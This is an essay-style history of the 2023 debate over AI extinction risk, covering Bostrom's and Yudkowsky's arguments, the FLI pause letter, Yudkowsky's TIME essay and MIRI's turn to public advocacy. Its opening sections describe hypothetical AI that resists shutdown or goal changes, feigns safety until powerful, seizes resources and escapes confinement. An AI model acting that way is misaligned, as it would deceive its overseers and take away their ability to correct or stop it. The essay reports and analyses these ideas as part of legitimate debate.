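# AI doomers and accelerationists in the public debate of 2023

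## The ideas and the communities before 2023

In 2023 the public began to debate an argument that a few specialist communities had worked on for about two decades. The argument is that people may build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves, lose control of it, and die out as a result. People who think this is likely became known as "doomers". Their opponents, the "accelerationists", want AI built faster and with little or no regulation. That year the two sides fought over open letters, manifestos, government policy and the leadership of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, before an audience mostly new to the argument.

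The danger at issue is an existential risk, or x-risk. *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term: any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but survival with a permanent loss of control over the future could also count.

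### The extinction argument

Fear of machines escaping control is nearly as old as the field of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more efficient. The modern version of this fear owes most to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist. In this version, AI systems will eventually exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, a level of ability that Bostrom and others call superintelligence. Their goals will not reliably be the ones their makers intended, and once such a system is running, people will be unable to correct it or switch it off.

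The claim about ability rests largely on self-improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own design would keep finding improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues weighed two opposing effects on the speed of this "intelligence explosion". Each advance makes AI better at AI research, which speeds up the next advance, but the easiest advances come first, which slows later progress. They thought the process would probably be fast, partly because a lack of new software ideas seemed to be holding back powerful AI, so plenty of spare hardware might be available to run it once those ideas came.

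The economist Robin Hanson had already disputed such a sudden jump in a long exchange of blog posts, which he and Yudkowsky later published as a book. The software premise has held up poorly, since the language models of the 2020s improved in large part because companies spent far more on computing. The extinction argument requires AI to overtake people at some point, but not necessarily overnight. A gradual rise in ability does, however, give people more chances to notice and fix mistakes.

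Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily have sensible goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a machine could apply that skill to counting grains of sand or making paperclips as well as to anything humans value. Bostrom claimed only that such minds are possible, and he did not say which minds engineers are likely to build. The practical difficulty is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought alignment was hard because human values are extremely complicated and people cannot simply look inward and write them down.

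Bostrom added a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why an odd goal might be dangerous. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so a capable system is likely to adopt them. A machine built to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone turns it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist both. Yudkowsky and colleagues applied the same reasoning to resources, arguing that an AI might have other uses for the energy and materials people need, and that human survival could therefore become unlikely even if the AI had no malice. They added that an unsafe system might pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

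That last possibility matters most for the claim that nobody could correct the error. Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in *AGI Ruin*, a LessWrong essay of June 2022 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least human breadth of ability). Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, but Yudkowsky argued that with a system able to kill everyone, they must succeed on the "first critical try". They can experiment beforehand only on weaker systems, and good behaviour in a weak system may not carry over to a strong one, which has options the weak one lacked. He also thought that careful developers could not solve the problem by abstaining, because others would reach the same capability within a few years. He set a low standard for success and would have accepted an AI that did some great protective task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He thought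 the problem was soluble in principle, and wrote that people would work it out if they had a century and unlimited retries.

People who accept much of this reasoning still draw very different conclusions from it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of Bostrom's 2014 book, summarizes his thesis as the claim that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky regarded catastrophe as close to certain on the current course. Others hesitated at an earlier step in the argument. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to a numbered list of premises from Yudkowsky, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the first premise so full of jargon that he could not tell whether he agreed with it. The evidence on all sides was thin because nobody before 2023 had a system on which to test the decisive steps, so the case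 consisted of reasoning about hypothetical agents.

### The people, the money and the laboratories

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong, which he started in 2009, became the centre of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. They worked out many of the arguments about AI in posts and comments. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and his *Superintelligence* was the first widely read book on the subject. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute followed in the United States in 2014.

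Effective altruism (EA), a larger movement, connected these groups. It took shape in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2000s and tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that the distant future matters so much morally that preventing extinction should come before almost anything else. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how EA, research on existential risk and AI safety grew into one community through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Close networks and a shared vocabulary helped the community grow, but they also created a risk of groupthink, according to the summary of that work in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

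Academic computer science took up the subject late and only in part. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned some of the philosophers' worries into technical problems, among them "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what the measure stands for. Yet as late as June 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* reported no known technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and described much of the thinking as still informal or non-technical. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field had no independent conference in early 2021. Journalists looking for the scientific case in 2023 therefore found much of it in blog posts.

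The money for AI safety came from a few technology fortunes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports estimates of about $9 million in total spending in 2017 and $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. The largest regular funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024. It spends mainly the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn was the main source of money for the next largest fund. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, far more than the whole field spent in a year. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, granted about $32 million in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt that November. These sums were large for a small research community, but the industry it worried about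 had far more money. Microsoft alone agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023.

Several founders of that industry shared the worry. Shane Legg, who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind, had discussed extinction from AI in a LessWrong interview in 2011. When Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a $1 billion non-profit project, the *Financial Times* reported concern about AI among its backers. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the same body of writing that inspired the doomers led Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, to co-found it. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff who thought the long-term risks were serious left to form Anthropic. The journalist Kevin Roose, who visited Anthropic in 2023, found that "dread was a dominant theme" in his conversations there, in a passage quoted on Willison's weblog. Some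 people who feared extinction built the technology anyway, hoping that careful developers would build it before others did.

The institutes, their funders and the safety teams inside the laboratories were together known in this debate as the AI safety camp. They were concerned mainly with catastrophic or existential risk from future systems. A separate AI ethics camp studied harm that AI was already doing, such as racial bias in hiring software and facial recognition, surveillance, and the treatment of workers. Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s but had different roots, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Safety grew out of alignment and existential risk, while a Mozilla researcher interviewed in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* described ethics as "more social justice-oriented". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network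 analysis of over 6,000 papers, found that each field kept largely to itself, with fragile links between them. In 2023 the two camps quarrelled openly over whose risks deserved attention.

### Doomers, boosters and p(doom)

The word "doomer" was in use by 2008 on forums whose members expected society to collapse when oil ran short. It later became the name for a cartoon of a despairing young man and for people who had given up on the climate. Applied to AI, it is usually contemptuous. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety community, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer, though a few outspoken people elsewhere do. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same publication that the word signals group membership among the people who use it, chiefly effective accelerationists (e/acc), whose online movement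 began in 2022. The word does not distinguish people who are nearly certain of catastrophe from those who put the chance at a few per cent and want it lower.

"Booster" is an old American word for someone who talks up a town or a business, and critics of the AI industry apply it to people who talk up AI. It is broader than "accelerationist", because a person can promote AI enthusiastically and still favour regulation. People called boosters tend to prefer "optimist" or "techno-optimist". Some executives have been called both boosters and doomers, because they have warned that AI might end humanity while promoting their own models.

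The expression p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, came from the rationalists' habit of putting numbers on beliefs. Its earliest known appearance is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, who was not a doomer. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom sells. He was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general. The narrower meaning, limited to AI, reached newspapers in 2023. By then some people in the community wanted to drop the term. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, points out that one person may mean death within ten years, another death within two centuries, and a third the chance of death if superintelligence arrives at all. Two people who both answer "10 per cent" may therefore disagree completely.

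### The press before ChatGPT

Research on news coverage of AI mostly found a focus on industry and business, although technologists often complained that newspapers were obsessed with killer robots. Rasmus Nielsen gathers the main studies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. An analysis of British coverage in 2018, led by J. Scott Brennen at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that the press there treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies from various countries and found that coverage was growing fast, was largely positive and stressed the economic side of AI.

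Press coverage of existential risk from AI came in bursts. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found about 200, the earliest from 2007. Even this small total includes part of the surge in coverage in spring 2023, because her search ran to June of that year. The search also missed articles that described the danger in other words, so it is better evidence of when the topic surfaced than of how much people wrote about it.

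The opening of the Cambridge centre caused the 2012 burst of coverage, and some tabloids called it a centre for "Terminator studies". In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, to warn in *The Independent* that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" the same year, and from 2015 he appeared regularly in Nerlich's articles. These stories made the news because of a famous name or a new institution, seldom because of a discovery about AI. Without a famous name, such ideas could meet with scepticism. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in *Scientific American*, begins with the interviewer's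 astonishment that smart people believe things he finds "preposterous".

### ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months. For most of them, it was the first AI system they could question about anything in ordinary language. Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage picked up only in January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft put a related chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival, Bard. As before, companies set much of the press's agenda.

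The Bing chatbot changed the tone of the debate. In February Roose, then a columnist at *The New York Times*, held a two-hour conversation with it in which it said that it loved him and wanted to be alive, and the newspaper put its wish to be alive in a headline. Roose's website says the exchange "sparked a global debate about AI safety", which overstates his part, since other reporters were also publishing "unhinged" messages from the chatbot. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected in Columbia Journalism Review to stories that credited a program with thinking and knowing. Her objection is fair, because a system trained to continue text can imitate a lovesick machine when its training data contains many of them. The case interested the safety camp because one of the world's largest companies had released a product whose behaviour it had plainly neither intended nor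 foreseen.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and Microsoft disclosed that Bing's chatbot had been running on it all along. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom tenth for its predecessor. Before the release, alignment researchers had helped train it to refuse harmful requests. A *Financial Times* article quoted by Nerlich gives two examples, a question about how to self-harm and a request for bigoted language that would get past Twitter's filters. The version without that training answered both, while the released model declined.

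## The March 2023 pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than a thousand people had signed it, the best known being Elon Musk. The same day, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too little. A day later, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die, and people in the room laughed.

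### What the institute asked for

The institute wanted all the main developers to pause training, the long, expensive computation that produces a new model, and outsiders to be able to check that they had. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI. Outsiders would audit the rules, which would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

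Press accounts often made the request sound broader than it was. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* called it an "urgent pause in research", and George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2023), a notice offering experts to journalists, had the heading "Tech Leaders Call for Pause on AI". The proposal would have let researchers continue almost all their work and the public keep using every product already on the market. The institute explained this in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and added that very few organisations could train such a large model anyway.

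The letter does not use the word "extinction". Its closest reference is a question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which appears alongside questions about propaganda and job losses. People who disagreed about the main danger could therefore sign the same text.

The letter's weakest phrase was "more powerful than GPT-4", because there was no agreed measure of power. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run and applying the pause above some threshold. This was workable, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known exactly where the threshold lay.

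The institute gave a more careful answer about what six months could achieve. It believed that the companies would like to slow down but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a joint public commitment would remove that fear. It admitted that the wider list of reforms would take longer, and argued that no other country could catch up in six months. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is only partly apt, because the biologists were mostly academics regulating their own research, whereas the AI companies were competing for a new market and had investors to satisfy.

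### The date and the number of signatures

The letter became public around 29 March 2023, although it is dated 22 March and many accounts give that as the day it appeared. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to it on a forum for effective altruists at 04:04 on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, signed it that day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) from Mila, the research institute he runs. Yudkowsky's essay of the same date describes the letter as published "today". The Future of Life Institute had been collecting signatures privately in the preceding days and had planned to keep the text under embargo for longer, but somebody shared it on social media. People also added false names to the list before the institute was ready.

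The signature counts are harder to reconcile. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures soon after the release, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 by 31 March. The institute's PDF of the letter recorded 27,565 on 5 May. In September the institute spoke of more than 30,000, and in August 2026 its website showed 31,810. A student paper of May 2023, discussed below, gives a figure of "over 50,000" without a source, nearly double the institute's count for that month. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives 33,700, which is slightly high, perhaps because the institute later removed names it could not verify. The safest figure is about 30,000. Anyone could sign on the website, so this is not a count of experts, although the survey report calls it one.

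Musk's name dominated the coverage. The opening sentence of the *New York Times* report mentions "more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers" but names only him. His prominence encouraged suspicion that he wanted to hold back OpenAI, which he had co-founded but no longer controlled. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the idea "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The institute said its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The Musk Foundation was nevertheless a major donor to the institute. Reuters first called it the primary donor, then issued a correction.

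### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the less famous signatories what they had meant by signing. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

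Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it unrealistic or even the wrong step. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic picture in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact.

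These signatories agreed that companies were moving too fast, and they wanted to draw attention to it. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators, and compared the industry's habits to running a railway on the motto "move fast and break things". Their worries included disinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many were also troubled that nobody could explain how the models reached their answers.

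A few were closer to Yudkowsky. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about extinction and thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, was harder to class as a doomer or a non-doomer. He talked mainly about scams, unemployment and damage to democracy, but he also thought that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot".

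The study cannot show how common any of these views were among the signatories. About three quarters of the people approached did not contribute, and the sample leans towards MIT, where Tegmark teaches. Struckman and Kupiec stress that it is also biased because it includes nobody who rejected the letter. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and let the interviewees approve how it presented them. Still, the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers before the release, and if many of the early signatories who replied did not believe in the apocalypse, the 30,000 signatures should not all be counted as support for the extinction argument.

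Some researchers objected to being cited in the letter. The institute had cited twelve works to support its opening claim about AI's "profound risks to society and humanity", ranging from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to research on the biases of language models. Four of the experts cited complained within days, according to Reuters. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and ignored "active harms right now". This criticism became the main reply of the AI ethics camp. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her work that present-day AI could already worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

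Tegmark answered that a citation meant only that the cited person endorsed that particular sentence. This defence is weak in Dori-Hacohen's case, because the sentence is about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and she argued that the danger does not depend on such intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in California, was also on the list and stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

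### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky had the opposite complaint, that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to remove it. He did not sign it for that reason, though in his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he expressed respect for those who had and agreed that six months would be better than nothing. He also thought the institute had picked the wrong threshold. He argued that the important threshold was the point at which AI became smarter than people, and that a laboratory might pass it without noticing because nobody could calculate where it lay.

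Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting everyone to die were mostly those of *AGI Ruin*, restated more plainly for a much larger audience. He argued that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would most likely not care about people and would have its own uses for the atoms they are made of. People would lose any conflict with it as surely as a ten-year-old would lose to the chess program Stockfish 15. They could not count on confining it to a computer, because an AI with an internet connection could email DNA sequences to laboratories that produce proteins from them, and so start building things in the physical world. Survival would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers in current models.

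Yudkowsky also argued that six months was too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to GPT-4, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. The thirty-year figure is a rough analogy rather than a calculation, but six months would be too short even if the true figure were five years. He also wrote that nobody had a plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and DeepMind, he claimed, had no plan at all. That was harsh on DeepMind, which employed an alignment team, but neither company had published a method that it could show would work on a superhuman system.

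Yudkowsky's essay also quoted an email from his partner about her daughter Nina, who had lost a tooth in the week GPT-4 came out, and described their grief at the thought that she might not grow up. He added that many AI researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because they believed others would continue if they resigned. He wanted the rest of humanity to solve that problem for them.

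Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms reduced the amount needed. Lowering the cap follows from his premises, but it means the controls would have to cover smaller and smaller computers for as long as research on algorithms continued. He considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

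### Air strikes and nuclear risk

Two passages on enforcement attracted most of the anger. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

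Business Insider called the article alarming and built its summary around the words "shut it all down". On social media, some people described the essay as a call for violence, and others said Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. Effective altruists were uneasy too. On their forum, one comment under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* described his position as support for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and treated it as a warning about following a simple calculation of consequences to crazy-sounding conclusions.

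Yudkowsky answered on Twitter over the next two days. On 30 March he argued that every law and treaty ultimately depends on force, and that people were attacking him for admitting it. He cited George Orwell's dislike of euphemism and wrote that honest advocates should state the downsides of their policies so that opponents can argue that those downsides are too great. He distinguished lawful force, such as a state enforcing a treaty, from what people ordinarily mean by violence.

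On 31 March Yudkowsky wrote that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that the allies should be ready to bomb a dangerous data centre by conventional means, even if it belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He argued that they should announce this well in advance, because he believed both world wars had begun partly through uncertainty about what would make countries fight. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

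Yudkowsky's essay does not propose using nuclear weapons, as he said, but his critics were right that he was prepared to make nuclear war more likely. Whether that is monstrous or prudent depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction from AI. If a superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, then accepting some risk of a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, is defensible. If the chance is a few per cent, or if nobody can tell whether a particular data centre is near the dangerous level, the same policy means risking millions of lives on a guess. Yudkowsky had written that the critical thresholds might not be obvious. This uncertainty was one of his reasons for wanting a complete halt, but it also makes his enforcement plan harder to justify in any particular case.

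### The White House briefing

At a White House briefing on 30 March, a reporter raised the letter with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary. According to the official transcript, the reporter, whom she addressed as Peter, said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already dealt with a number of the challenges, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Much of the briefing was about Russia's detention of the American reporter Evan Gershkovich and a school shooting in Nashville.

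He then cited an expert from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The transcript records laughter, after which Jean-Pierre laughed and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he went on. She returned to the comprehensive process. He asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she answered that the administration was taking the matter very seriously but she did not want to get ahead of its findings. When she said he had laid out the risks in a very dramatic way, he asked if anything could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and the room laughed again. "Thank you for the drama," she said. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic" and returned to Gershkovich.

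In the same forum discussion of the essay, an effective altruist compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television presenters refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the laughter followed the reporter's deadpan questions and is poor evidence of what officials thought. The press secretary's answers are more informative. She cited a blueprint on safety, civil rights and civil liberties in the design of AI systems, and had nothing prepared on extinction. The reporter had also changed Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky had predicted what would probably happen if someone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, and had written that none of the danger depended on whether AI was conscious. The reporter presented the prediction as certain and unconditional, then asked about self-awareness.

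### After the six months

The companies did not pause, and they went on to train many systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter appeared. This made it easier to believe that he had wanted time to catch up, though the founders of several earlier laboratories had also feared the technology they built. His motives have no bearing on whether the other signatories were right.

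When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In it, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also signed, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and no new laws.

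It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these events, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians at the same time. Its effect on the companies is also hard to judge. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the laboratories had slowed down a little, but that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster.

### Why MIRI turned to the public

The reception of Yudkowsky's essay surprised his institute, MIRI, which had worked on alignment for about twenty years and spoken mainly to technical people. MIRI was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. It changed course around 2003, when Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that their latest research programme had "largely failed".

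MIRI then changed course again. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in a strategy update that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). One reason was that the institute had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The other was that ordinary people and policymakers had proved much more willing to listen than it had assumed. The *TIME* essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and leading scientists had begun to speak openly about extinction. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute said it was now more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. If they would not, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical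 means to stop dangerous projects later.

MIRI chose to be as blunt as Yudkowsky's essay. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) rejected advice to be more diplomatic and to stay within the range of opinions that politicians consider respectable. It argued that other groups were already doing this, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. It also believed that the usual bargaining would weaken any law until it was ineffective. It preferred to have fewer allies who understood exactly what they were supporting. The pause letter had taken the more diplomatic approach. Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter aimed to get as many people as possible on board with "some common ground". It attracted many supporters, including famous ones, but many of them did not believe its central warning.

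Some people close to MIRI doubted the decision. Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff, dissented in MIRI's update. She thought research was what the institute did best, and that solid technical arguments aimed at government advisers and laboratory leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected that only ten or twenty people had ever made an original attempt at the alignment problem, which was weak evidence that it could not be solved in time. Another warned that an institute known for saying alignment research could not make progress would lose its credibility on everything else if the research appeared to do so. MIRI (2024) also posted the update on the Effective Altruism Forum. There, a member of a group that studies how to communicate the risk thought the *TIME* essay had not sounded professional enough, but reported that it had done fairly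 well with readers in the group's own tests.

The communications strategy included plans for "a short, powerful book for general audiences". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title condenses a sentence from Yudkowsky's reply to his critics on 31 March 2023, and the claim has the same condition, that someone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. The much stronger models released since GPT-4 have not refuted the claim, because it is about systems more capable than those. This also makes it hard to test before it is too late to matter, although the behaviour of weaker systems can be evidence for or against some of the steps in the argument.

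### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute also released a new text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, a month after the book. The printed date is 22 September, so the confusion over dates may well recur. The statement is a single sentence that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

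The institute had moved towards Yudkowsky in two respects. The new demand has no time limit, and it concerns AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, which he had said was the real issue. The March 2023 letter had used the latest commercial model as its benchmark. The statement contains nothing about how to enforce the ban, so its supporters did not have to take a position on inspections, chips or air strikes. They also disagreed on what to call it. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

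The signatories were more varied than in 2023. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates alongside Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000, a figure some accounts also give for the 2023 letter. Later totals vary even on the institute's own websites, from 71,390 on the statement's page in July 2026 to 134,015 on the institute's list of open letters in August.

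An opinion poll of American adults accompanied the statement. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and only 5% supported the current unregulated course. The poll does not support Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because that 95% includes people with no opinion and people who would change the status quo in some other way. On the poll's more direct question, the figure was 64%. A clear majority is still notable for a position that few politicians had taken up, although the organisation reporting it was campaigning for that position.

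The Future of Life Institute has since put more effort into mass campaigning, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar drive for AI regulation across the United States. That September, when world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence, the institute welcomed the call and said the situation required "practical solutions".

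## Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and the effects on researchers

In 2019 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and most other recent AI, trains neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, by adjusting the strength of the connections. In the spring of 2023 Hinton and Bengio publicly warned that the technology they had helped create might end humanity, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly said it would not.

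### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Hinton was leaving Google, where he was a vice president. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023). He said the company had "acted very responsibly" and thought his praise would be more credible after he left. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, CBS News had asked him in March, while he was still at Google, whether AI could wipe out humanity. He answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

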